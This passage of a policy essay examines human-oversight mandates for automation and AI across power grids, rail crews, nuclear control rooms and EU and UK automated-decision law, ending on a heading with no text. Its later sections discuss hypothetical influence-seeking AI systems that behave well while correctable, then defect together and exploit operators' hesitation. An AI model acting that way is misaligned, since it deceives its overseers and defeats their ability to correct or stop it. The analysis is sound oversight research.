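None of the operator standards described here forbids an AI system from setting how much a power plant generates. Ordinary software already does this in the organised US electricity markets, where a program calculates the cheapest safe output for each plant about every five minutes and the grid operator sends out the results electronically. In some control rooms a dispatcher first approves each set of results, about 288 times a day, but the NERC operator standards do not require this approval.

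NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel, so a message that an AI dispatcher composes and sends by itself probably isn't one. Sending the message is still lawful, because the TOP-001 standard lets a company maintain reliability through "its own actions". But TOP-001 requires recipients to obey only Operating Instructions, so a power plant that ignored the AI's message might break its contract or the market's rules without breaching the standard.

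This matters most in an emergency, when a grid operator may need a reluctant utility to cut off thousands of homes. The grid operator will want the order to be legally binding, so it will want a person to give it. The easiest way to comply is for a human operator to read the AI's instruction over the telephone. NERC's communication rules require the recipient to repeat a spoken instruction back and the operator to confirm it. If a call takes one minute, one operator can give at most 60 instructions an hour. Electronic instructions would be faster, because the operator would need only to press a key.

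A NERC white paper of November 2024 on AI in real-time operations gives the clearest official statement that people should keep the last word, saying operators should have "the final input" on actions that AI generates. If this were binding, it could be either an approval rule, under which operators confirm every action, or an override rule, under which they have the last chance to change one. The white paper isn't a standard, though, so a company would face no penalty for ignoring it.

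The white paper also surveys the industry's uses of AI and has a chapter on human factors. The American Public Power Association quotes a passage from it that pairs interest in AI with recognition of the grid's "increasing complexity and complicatedness". An operator who has the final input but needs AI because there is too much data to follow will struggle to check its advice against the same data.

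Grid operators' own accounts mostly describe AI as an adviser. The Texas grid operator ERCOT expects machine learning to give its staff recommendations "during critical moments" (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). A briefing by ISON (2024), an international group of system operators, describes research on AI for automated decision support, along with custom assistants for looking up procedures. PJM concluded from its own trials that AI has enormous potential, but did not expect the industry to realise it overnight (*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

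The US national laboratory for renewable energy has gone further by developing eGridGPT, a language model for grid work described in a report from NREL. A later presentation on generative AI for grid operations by NLR (2025) stresses deference to expertise and a reluctance to simplify, principles drawn from research on organisations that rarely have accidents. All of these accounts predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are better evidence of what the industry intended than of what the software can now do. AI remains an adviser in them because the companies are cautious. If a company decided to give AI a larger role, the operator standards would not require it to get NERC's permission.

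### Too fast for a person

Many of a grid's automatic responses finish before a person can respond. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and minutes to work out what has gone wrong on a grid.

| Function | Typical time | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Relays and circuit breakers isolate a faulty line | 0.05–0.1 seconds | Automatic |
| Load shedding disconnects customers when frequency falls too far | Under a second | Automatic |
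| Generators adjust their output to the frequency | Seconds | Automatic |
| Automatic generation control sends plants new targets | Every 2–6 seconds | Automatic |
| Dispatch software finds the cheapest safe output | About every 5 minutes | Software, with an operator able to intervene |
| An operator diagnoses a problem and gives instructions | Minutes | Person |

Load shedding shows how little grid law relies on human approval. Cutting off customers is among the most serious decisions on a grid, yet NERC's standards require companies to automate it when frequency falls. Requiring an operator to confirm each disconnection would make a collapse more likely. Here too, engineers have to exercise oversight in advance, by setting the thresholds that trigger disconnection.

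Christiano's worry about delegation doesn't apply to this automation, because a relay that follows a fixed rule can't pursue aims of its own. The need for speed is a good reason to use automatic control but a weaker reason to use AI, since fixed rules already cover most of the tasks that are too fast for people. AI would add most in diagnosis and planning, which are slow enough for a person to check at least some of the decisions.

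The growth of data centres has made the fast problems worse. When the voltage dips, a data centre may disconnect from the grid and switch to its own generators to protect its computers. If many do so together, the grid suddenly has far too much generation. According to papers for NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), there have been many such losses of demand since 2022, and planning studies had predicted none of them.

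In May 2026 NERC responded with its third alert ever at the highest level. NERC's later summary, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), explains that these drops happen in seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses". Six of the alert's seven actions are therefore engineering work. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks grid companies to collect better data on data centres, study where the grid could become unstable, test new sites before they open, and help them stay connected through brief faults.

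The seventh action does involve operators. It calls for control rooms to set up direct communication with data centres, so that they can send instructions by voice or electronically before an emergency develops. This would help with a heatwave or a planned outage, but not with a loss that is over before anyone can make a call.

Companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot fine them for declining to take the actions it calls for. Binding rules may follow, since FERC ordered NERC in July to write mandatory standards for these loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), and in November NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel,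 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These measures treat AI as a customer that draws power and don't address whether it should run the grid.

### The Virginia disturbance of July 2026

Six days after FERC's order, PJM had the largest sudden loss of data centre demand in its history. According to PJM (2026), it began at 07:56 on 22 July with a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in the utility Dominion's territory in northern Virginia. Protection equipment correctly cleared the fault, but data centres had already responded to the disturbance by switching to backup generators. The drop in demand raised the voltage on the lines, which caused more data centres to switch.

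PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4 percent, from 99,984 MW before the event to 96,205 MW after it, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026). The frequency reached 60.092 hertz. The area control error, which measures how far a region is from balancing its own supply and demand, reached 3,928 MW of excess generation. A network of home sensors recorded voltage disturbances as far as Chicago, according to *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026).

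PJM's published sequence gives times only to the minute, so the shorter times in the table below are typical engineering values. The last column assumes that a certified operator stays at every position, as PER-003 requires.

| Time after the fault | Step | Who or what acts today | Could an AI agent do it under the operator standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 seconds | Isolate the faulty line | Relays and breakers | Yes, but a fixed rule is faster and easier to test |
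| Within the first minute | Switch data centres to backup power, in two waves | Customers' own equipment | Yes, because the operator standards do not cover customers' equipment |
| Seconds | Reduce output as frequency rises | Generators' automatic controls | Yes, but with little to gain |
| Seconds to minutes | Send power plants lower targets | Automatic generation control | Yes |
| Minutes | Find the cause and bring down the voltage | Operators, with software | Yes, as the company's "own actions" |
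| Minutes | Order another company to act, with a duty to obey | Operators | Probably not, because the order must come from operating personnel |
| Within 30 minutes | Assess whether the grid could survive another failure | Mostly software | Yes, because the company need only ensure that someone or something does it |
| Later | Agree with data centres when to reconnect | People | Yes for planning, but a binding order needs a person |

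Under these standards, only binding orders to other companies clearly require a human. PER-003 would still require a certified operator at each position, but that operator could watch an AI agent do almost all the other work.

No operator could have prevented the loss, because it was over within the minute in which the fault occurred. An AI agent in the control room would also have been too late, since the decisions that mattered had already been made in the settings of the data centres' power supplies. Operators could influence the recovery. The imbalance returned to its permitted range within nine minutes, and the standard allows 30. PJM reports no significant effect on reliability and credits its own and Dominion's operators with quick "controlling actions", though automatic generation control presumably contributed to the recovery.

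Such actions can include disconnecting capacitor banks, devices that raise voltage. Operators did this to bring the voltage down in a smaller event two years earlier, in July 2024, when about 1,500 MW of data centre demand left the same part of the grid. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, explains that some data centres count voltage dips and switch to backup power after three in a minute. This setting makes sense for each owner because repeated dips can damage equipment, but when a whole cluster of data centres uses similar settings, one faulty line can disconnect them all. Planners missed this correlated failure even though it came from simple, fixed rules that they could study, with no AI in the decision.

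### The case for more automation

Operators had time to prevent the 2003 blackout but did not use it. A monitoring system that detected the alarm failure, or recommended cutting off 1,500 MW of demand, could have spared 50 million people the outage. A modern AI agent might do this well because it can compare every reading on the grid with thousands of past events and does not get tired.

The workload is also growing. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, lists data overload and the mental load on operators among the reasons to use machine learning. NERC warns in its board papers that demand from data centres and similar sites could grow exponentially over the next four years. Ting, the company behind the sensors, recalls that after earlier losses of less than 2,000 MW, a senior PJM executive publicly asked what would happen if the loss were 3,000 or 5,000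 MW. Operators have since seen a loss of more than 3,000 MW, and it is reasonable to want help before one reaches 5,000 MW.

Without that help, a grid company whose staff can't analyse the system quickly enough has to keep wide safety margins, so it runs more expensive plants and turns away new customers. A blackout that better software could have prevented can also kill people, such as those who rely on medical equipment at home.

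### The case for keeping operators practised

The same blackout is also a reason to keep operators able to work without the software. FirstEnergy's operators trusted a screen that had stopped updating its alarms, and for more than an hour they dismissed telephone calls from other companies that suggested something was wrong. A more capable system would fail less often, but its operators would have less reason to doubt it. If several neighbouring control rooms used the same AI model, they might also lose the outside view that those calls provided.

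Operators' practice matters most after a collapse. In April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds as voltages rose out of control. Restoring them took until the early hours of the next day. Engineers had to start a few power plants without outside supply, connect them to small islands of demand, and join the islands together. A person has minutes or hours for each of these decisions, so human reaction time is not a reason to take them away from people. An AI agent that runs in a distant data centre may also be unavailable then, because it needs power and communications that the operators are still trying to restore.

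NERC's standards partly protect operators' ability to work without automation. Grid companies must provide simulator training, train operators to restore the system, keep a backup control room or an equivalent service, and staff it with certified people when they use it. But neither PER-003 nor PER-005 requires operators to work any share of their normal shifts without automation. A pilot can fly an approach by hand in good weather at little risk, but switching off the tools in a live control room leaves millions of customers with less protection. Simulators are therefore the sensible place to practise, provided that some exercises remove the AI or make it give wrong advice.

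A recovery would also need workers other than the certified operators. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. In North America, PER-003 does not require companies to employ such crews, and the only NERC training rule aimed at them requires two hours every two years for those with unusual tasks in a restoration plan. A utility could replace many of these workers with remote-controlled switches and still meet the legal staffing requirements for its control room.

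## How mandates are loosened, and what slows it

No staffing rule protects the jobs of a utility's field crews. But where a mandate covers jobs a company wants to automate, the company has a reason to get it loosened. The company seldom needs a repeal, because a mandate can weaken in at least seven ways.

| Route | What changes | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | A legislature or regulator removes the duty | A formal proposal, usually with a period for public comment |
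| Delay | The duty stays in the text but starts later | A new start date, especially with an exemption for systems already in use |
| Waiver | A regulator lifts the duty for one company or period | Repeated renewals and a growing list of holders |
| Reinterpretation | The same words get a looser meaning | New guidance or definitions while the main text stays the same |
| New category | A parallel rule covers new designs | New applicants choose the new rule, so the old one covers a shrinking share |
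| Sampling | Reviewers check only some decisions | Decisions grow much faster than hours of review |
| Paper role | A person still signs but no longer checks | Reviews that last seconds |

The first routes in the table need a public act, which opponents can fight. Sampling and paper roles can develop inside a company without any change in the law, as happened at Cigna, and outsiders learn of them only if they see the company's records.

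An official redefinition can be easy to overlook when the original requirement stays in place. The 1968 road traffic convention still requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, however, an added article has treated that requirement as met, even without a human driver, while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules.

### Two-person train crews

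About five people worked on each American train in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a ruling on crew size by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The remaining two are a locomotive engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) set no minimum crew size while crews shrank.

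In July 2013 a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the fires and explosions killed 47 people. The engineer had left the train for the night with too few hand brakes set, and it rolled downhill into the town. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the accident, but within a month of the derailment the FRA had asked its advisory committee to study crew size.

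The FRA proposed a two-person rule in March 2016 and withdrew it in May 2019, saying its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. Another appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the FRA had not addressed the safety concerns that most commenters raised. The agency proposed a new rule in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favour. The final rule took effect on 10 June 2024, almost eleven years after Lac-Mégantic.

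It requires at least two crew members by default, with these main exemptions:

- Small and mid-sized freight railroads can run one-person trains after notifying the FRA and adopting some safety rules, if the trains carry no hazardous materials.
- If they had already run one-person trains for at least two years, they can continue, even with hazardous materials.
- The largest freight railroads, and any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person, need the FRA's approval. They must submit a risk assessment and show that their plan is "as safe or safer than" using two people.
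- The rule does not apply to trains that someone drives by remote control.

The FRA's 2022 proposal was stricter than the final rule because it would have banned one-person crews from carrying hazardous materials altogether. Like the two-pilot rule, the final rule does not limit how much of the work a machine does.

Six railroads and two trade associations sued. On 11 August 2026 the court rejected all their arguments by two votes to one. The largest railroads mainly argued that no data showed one-person crews to be less safe. The majority replied that major rail accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, so an agency that needed statistical proof could not act until crashes had happened. It accepted other evidence, including research on crews' mental workload and testimony about accidents that a second person had prevented. The FRA had also listed eight of a conductor's safety functions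 that positive train control, an automatic system for preventing certain collisions and derailments, does not perform.

Some of the evidence was weaker than the majority acknowledged. The rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022, but most trains had at least two crew members, so the rise does not show what a second person contributes. The dissenting judge also objected that the FRA had not linked these accidents to crew size. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person crews have run safely and that Congress had declined to set a minimum crew size.

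The rule's cost depends on what railroads would have done without it. It costs little more than paperwork if they would have kept two people anyway, but if they would have dropped the conductor, it costs the conductor's wages. For example, a railroad with 5,000 conductors at $120,000 a year each would spend $600 million annually on them. The railroads argued that the FRA had not fully counted these lost savings. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule* reports that they also noted that the agency's cost estimate for the 2016 version was higher than the estimate it adopted in 2024.

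The ruling leaves the rule in force, but a later FRA could still repeal it if it gave better reasons than in 2019. The FRA could also loosen the rule less conspicuously through special approvals. Luczak reports in *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions* that the editor of the trade magazine Railway Age thinks the rule makes one-person trains extremely difficult, if not impossible. That may be true today, but "as safe or safer" becomes easier to show as automation improves. The FRA also expects its rule to override state laws on crew size, so states may be unable to replace any protection the FRA removes.

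### Nuclear control rooms

The staffing rule for American nuclear plants is stricter than the grid's because it sets the number of operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), in 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island. A plant with one running reactor needs four licensed operators on each shift, two of them senior, and a plant that runs two reactors from one control room needs five. The rule gives no number for a control room that runs more than two reactors.

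NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, wanted to run twelve from one control room. The reactors are designed to shut down and cool without pumps, outside power or operator action, so the company argued that they need fewer operators. It asked for an exemption and tested crews on a simulator. In 2020 the NRC accepted six licensed operators for all twelve reactors, and in 2021, after more tests, it accepted three.

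| Plant | Licensed operators per shift | Reactors per operator | Megawatts per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 1,000 MW reactors, one control room | 5 | 0.4 | 400 |
| Twelve 50 MW NuScale reactors, 2020 plan | 6 | 2 | 100 |
| Twelve 50 MW NuScale reactors, 2021 plan | 3 | 4 | 200 |

Each NuScale operator would watch up to ten times as many reactors as an operator at the conventional plant, but half as much generating capacity. The smaller crew would therefore still provide more operators per unit of capacity, which is the relevant measure if the concern is how much electricity a society would lose when automation fails.

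The exemption has not yet affected any operating control room. NuScale's first American customer, a Utah-based group of utilities, cancelled its project in 2023 after the target price of its power rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

Cost pressure is much stronger for the smallest reactors. Keeping four positions filled around the clock takes about 22 people, or $4.4 million a year if each costs $200,000. A 1,000 MW reactor running 90 percent of the time produces 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so the crew adds about 56 cents to the cost of each one. A 5 MW reactor produces only 39,400, so the same crew adds about $112, which is most of the average American retail price of electricity. A company could hardly sell such a reactor to ordinary customers under the 1983 staffing numbers.

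In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a set of regulations that removes this obstacle. It finished more than a year before Congress's deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the older regulations largely suit big water-cooled reactors and fit many new designs badly. Part 53 is optional and leaves the older routes in place. It also covers existing reactor technologies, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

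Part 53 allows reduced staffing and remote operation, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*. It also introduces "generally licensed" operators. A general licence covers everyone who meets the regulation's conditions, so the NRC does not have to examine and license each operator.

This is the new-category route. Operators at existing plants lose nothing, and nobody yet holds the jobs that future plants won't need, so there is little organised opposition. The safety case may well be sound for a reactor that cools itself. But 50.54(m) also requires operators to be on site, and a company that runs dozens of small reactors from one distant room could lose control of all of them through a single communications failure. If the reactors shut themselves down, that would prevent a radiation accident, but they would stop supplying power.

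The NRC has also added expiry dates to some of its rules, which would normally stay in force until repealed. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026) reports that, under a presidential order, several will expire automatically on 8 January 2027 unless the agency extends the date. A separate order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, so the 1983 staffing numbers may also change for existing plants.

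### Automated decisions about people

Britain has already reversed the default in its data protection law. Until 2026 it followed Article 22 of the GDPR, which in principle requires a human to take part in significant decisions about people. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law in June 2025, and its main data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations can now fully automate most such decisions if they tell people about them, provide human intervention, and offer a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

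In return, the Act defines a fully automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so the rules still apply if a clerk merely clicks "approve". But an employer caught relying on such a clerk now usually has to offer the safeguards rather than stop automating.

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a month and must have an employee review each one. At ten minutes per application, that takes about 16,700 hours, or 119 full-time staff working 140 hours a month. If the mandate is loosened to require review only when an applicant contests the decision, and 2 percent do, the lender needs two or three reviewers. Anyone who asks is still guaranteed a human review, but the lender can make fifty times as many automated decisions with the original 119 staff.

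The European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised savings from the whole package at €5 billion by 2029. The British government expected its Act to add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. Both figures cover more than automated decisions, so they can't be used to work out the cost of human review.

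The Commission wanted to turn Article 22 from a right not to face automated decisions into a statement of when organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon a prohibition that allows limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to loosen the exception for contracts, which applies when automation is "necessary". Regulators have read that word strictly, so a lender whose staff could make the decision has trouble relying on the exception. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even if a human could make the decision.

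EU governments resisted the new structure more than the looser test for contracts. An early draft from the Council, which represents them, dropped the new structure, and EDRi welcomed that in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, confirms that the prohibition would stay but keeps the looser test in a recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts read a law. If the recital survives, a bank could automate many loan decisions that its staff now make, even though Article 22 would look almost unchanged.

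The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that Parliament still had to agree its own, and noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy. The changes to Article 22 are therefore still pending. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on the same day as those changes, became law in July. White &amp; Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated it from the package so they could postpone the high-risk duties before they began. In this case, at least, legislators agreed on a delay much faster than on a change of principle.

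Other parts of the package could weaken Article 22 without amending it. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that finds the package weakens all workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used one of these rights, access to their own data, to defend themselves at work. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, would let organisations refuse access requests as excessive if they can demonstrate an abusive intention. This is narrower than the Commission's version, but any new ground for refusal could make it harder to find out whether a human reviewed a decision.

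### Accountability without a reviewer

Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, suggested in May that retaining overall accountability matters more than individual review.

This position suits banking, where software may screen millions of payments a day, too many for people to check individually. British rules already make named senior managers answerable for parts of a bank's business, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Holding these managers responsible is fairer than blaming a junior reviewer who had ten seconds to check a decision.

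Accountability does not limit delegation, though, because one executive can answer for a thousand decisions or a billion. It also works mostly through fear of later punishment, which may be weak when every bank has bought the same model and each executive can say that the whole industry did the same. Fining them all would not bring back staff who knew how to process payments by hand.

### When loosening is right

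A mandate can cause deaths if the machine is safer without a human. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Rules written for old technology can also block safer replacements. If each NuScale reactor needed the four operators that a single reactor needs today, a twelve-reactor plant would need 48 per shift, and a utility might keep running a coal plant instead. On this argument, regulators should compare results with and without the human, and remove the human when results are better without one.

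The trouble is that ordinary safety records say little about rare joint failures. Suppose that automation would cut deaths in some sector from 100 a year to 50. Suppose also that removing the staff creates a yearly probability $p$ of a joint failure that they could have contained, and that it would kill 10,000 people. Loosening then lowers expected deaths only if

$$10{,}000\,p < 50,$$

which means that $p$ must be below 0.5 percent. Experience will not settle that for a long time. Even if $p$ were 1 percent, twice the limit, there would be a 61 percent chance of fifty years without such a failure ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$).

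Anyone could use this reply against any automation by imagining a large enough disaster, so it needs limits. It is strongest where many sites depend on the same software and the people a company wants to remove could take over if it failed. It is a weak argument for keeping operators at a reactor that needs no one to cool it, or for keeping a reviewer who clicks through fifty files in ten seconds. The case for caution seems clearest in airline cockpits, since thousands of aircraft share a design and the second pilot can land the plane.

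### What slows loosening

**Organised workforces** are the most visible obstacle to loosening mandates. The rail union SMART-TD joined the lawsuit to defend the crew rule, and BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, filed a supporting brief. BLET credits the Trump administration with defending a rule made under Biden, so support for two-person crews has crossed party lines. Pilots have similar influence, but unions can lose, as the pilots' union did over the flight engineer in 1981. Loan applicants have no equivalent body, and few would know that the law had changed.

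**Accidents** can create or save a mandate whether or not more staff would have helped. After a freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, senators proposed a Railway Safety Act that would require two-person crews, although that train had three people on board. Trains' *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews* describes the bill as long-stalled by April 2024, which suggests that such pressure fades quickly. Accidents can also lead lawmakers to require automation. In 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal while its engineer was sending text messages, and the resulting collision killed 25 people. Congress responded by requiring positive train control.

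**Liability** discourages a company from being the first to remove human oversight. After a crash, lawyers for the victims will ask why the company dropped a safeguard that its competitors kept. Once automation becomes normal, liability has the opposite effect, because the lawyers can ask why the company let a tired employee overrule a better machine. Fines depend on the mandate even more than liability does. A company that breaches Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, but a wider exception would remove that risk for the decisions it covered.

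**Insurance** can keep a staffing requirement in place after it is removed from the law. Insurers of small business jets often demand a second pilot or extra training where the law allows one pilot. Insurers are less suited to covering correlated failures, because they stay solvent by covering losses that rarely happen together. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A company without cover has to bear its own losses, which should make a large, cautious company delegate less, though a small one may accept the risk of bankruptcy.

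Needing **international agreement** slows changes because more governments have to consent. An airline that wanted to fly passengers abroad with one pilot would probably need the countries on its routes to accept this, while an American railroad mostly has to persuade one agency. But an international agreement can also loosen a requirement for many countries at once, as the new article in the road traffic convention did.

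### The cases compared

The table puts the cases in this section beside those from the earlier ones.

| Case | Kind of rule | Pressure to loosen | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineers on US airliners | Staffing | Cockpit automation and wages | Disappeared after 1981 |
| Two pilots on airliners | Staffing | Wages, especially on long flights | Kept |
| Two-person US train crews | Staffing | Wages | Adopted in 2024 with exemptions, upheld in 2026 |
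| US nuclear control rooms | Staffing | Cost of operators at small reactors | Optional alternative for new plants |
| Cigna's medical reviews | Approval | Cost of doctors' time | Existed largely on paper for years |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Approval | Shortage of doctors | Waived for a pilot |
| Automated decisions in the UK | Approval | Business costs and growth | Mostly replaced by review on request |
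| Automated decisions in the EU | Approval | Compliance costs | Pending |
| High-risk AI systems in the EU | Override | Compliance costs and missing standards | Delayed to 2027 and 2028 |

Staffing rules seem to last better than approval and override rules, at least when they protect people who already hold the jobs and can organise. Two of the four staffing rules have survived largely intact, both with the support of strong unions, while none of the four approval and override rules with a settled outcome has. This is probably because an inspector can count a crew, and crew members notice at once when someone proposes to remove them.

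Eight settled cases are far too few to prove this. If chance alone decided which two of the eight rules survived, both would be staffing rules 21 percent of the time. The surviving rules also differ from the others in several ways. They cover unionized workers in transport, where accidents are sudden and public, so the table cannot show which of these features protected them.

The choice of cases probably exaggerates the contrast too, because disputes and scandals attract more attention than approval rules that nobody challenges. Doctors still have to authorise prescriptions in most American states, and counting each state separately would make approval rules look much more durable. The contrast also depends on when the cases are assessed. In 2020, after the FRA had withdrawn its first proposal for two-person train crews, that case would have counted as a defeat for staffing rules.

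## Comparing what the law permits with a dangerous level of delegation

Even a durable mandate helps against a joint failure only if it keeps delegation below a dangerous level, and there is no agreed figure for that level. Christiano describes a condition in which society could no longer recover, and Karnofsky estimates how many AI systems could run at once, but neither gives a threshold that a regulator could enforce.

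A single percentage of work delegated to AI would be a misleading measure of danger, because the danger also depends on what the work is and whether people could take it over. A country where AI did 90 percent of the translation could probably go without it for a month with modest disruption. But a region where AI did 30 percent of the work of running the grid, and nobody could do that work by hand, might lose power within hours of losing the AI.

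### What a dangerous level would measure

An assessment would start by listing the functions delegated to AI systems and how long people could go without each one before suffering serious harm. This time, $w$, might be minutes for a power grid, hours for a hospital's drug orders, days for wage payments and months for most loans.

For each function, the assessor would then need to know how many people it takes to run the function by hand at the lowest acceptable level ($n$) and how many qualified people could be at work within the time $w$ ($a$). People can resume the function in time only if $a \geq n$. Few of the mandates in earlier sections require anyone to work out either number.

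The assessor would also have to find out which functions could fail together because they share a dependency, such as an underlying model or a cloud provider. Ten hospitals that lose their software in the same hour can't lend each other staff, as they could if the failures happened on different days.

An ordinary software fault has shown that counting the affected machines can badly underestimate the harm. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. The company withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and some airlines, hospitals and banks took days to recover.

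### Three compliant organisations and one model

Oversight mandates mostly apply to one system, device, control room or decision at a time. Suppose a hospital group, a bank and a grid company serve the same region and buy AI agents from three different vendors, and all the agents use the same underlying model.

At the hospital group, the agent drafts drug orders and a clinician approves each one. The bank's agent screens payments and decides on loans, and a person reviews any decision that a customer contests. The grid company's agent plans power plant output and switching, and a certified operator staffs every position. We assume that all three comply with the law. The figures below are invented.

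| Organisation | Needed to run by hand ($n$) | Available in time ($a$) | Time before serious harm ($w$) | Share of the work people could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 300 | 180 | Hours | 60% |
| Bank | 400 | 40 | Two days | 10% |
| Grid company | 12 | 4 | Minutes | 33% |

Suppose the model's developer releases an update that misjudges rare but serious cases. All three organisations have to stop using their agents on the same day. The hospital group planned to send patients to a neighbouring hospital, but that hospital turns out to use the same model. The bank planned to call its vendor, but all the vendor's other customers are calling too. The hospitals also need electricity, and the grid company needs working payments to buy fuel.

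Each organisation may have judged its own risk correctly. If each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its agent, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three lose their agents in the same year is one in a million. If a tenth of those failures come from the shared model, the chance rises to about one in 1,000. Aircraft designers have to look for such shared causes within one aircraft, but no regulator in the example has to look for them across a hospital, a bank and a grid.

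The EU AI Act comes closest in its rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model's reach counts towards that classification, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer of a model classified this way must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties may make a shared fault less likely, but they don't require hospitals, banks or grid companies to keep staff who could do the work themselves.

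### What the stop button achieves

At the grid company, the stop button works perfectly and leaves four people with the work of twelve.

Those four would prioritize some tasks instead of doing a third of everything. They would probably hold power plants at their last safe output, watch the most heavily loaded lines and cut off some customers if they had to. That could prevent the larger losses of a grid collapse and damaged equipment, but service would not continue as before.

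Off-duty staff would help, but most of them would arrive long after the first dangerous minutes. A company with four positions to fill around the clock employs about 20 certified operators. If all of them worked twelve hours a day, which they could keep up for a few days, they would supply 240 of the 288 hours that twelve positions need each day.

The shortage also affects whether operators stop the agent at all. If a fault halves the quality of the agent's work and four people can cover only a third of that work, the operators may reasonably leave the agent running. The more a company delegates, the worse a fault has to be before stopping the system is the better choice. In a correlated defection, stopping could be right almost regardless of the damage it causes, but operators who expect it to cause a blackout will want to be sure the defection is real first, and a hostile system could use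 the delay.

Article 14 of the AI Act refers to a halt in a "safe state". A factory robot can reach that state by standing still, but a hospital ward or a power grid stays safe only while somebody is running it.

### Why a clean record says little

A company could answer that its AI has worked for years without a serious error, which is good evidence that ordinary faults are rare. If reviewers reliably check a million decisions and find no serious errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about three per million, provided future cases resemble past ones.

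A correlated failure is likely to begin when that condition no longer holds. A flaw that causes errors only in a war or a market panic will not show up in five calm years of records, and every copy of the model has it.

For a correlated defection, the record is weaker still, because Christiano's influence-seeking systems would behave well for as long as people could correct them. Suppose that before seeing any evidence, an inspector puts a probability $q$ on a system being of this kind. Suppose also that such a system would certainly produce a clean record, and that a harmless one would do so with probability $r$. After a clean record, the probability becomes

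$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)r}.$$

If harmless systems always produce clean records too, $r=1$ and the probability stays at $q$. If they sometimes make honest mistakes, so that $r=0.9$, a starting estimate of 5 percent rises to 5.5 percent. The increase is negligible, but under these assumptions no amount of good behaviour can lower the estimate. Tests can lower it if they give a system a convincing opportunity to misbehave, or if they examine its internal workings, because harmless and influence-seeking systems might then give different results.

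### The 1,200 agents that found each other

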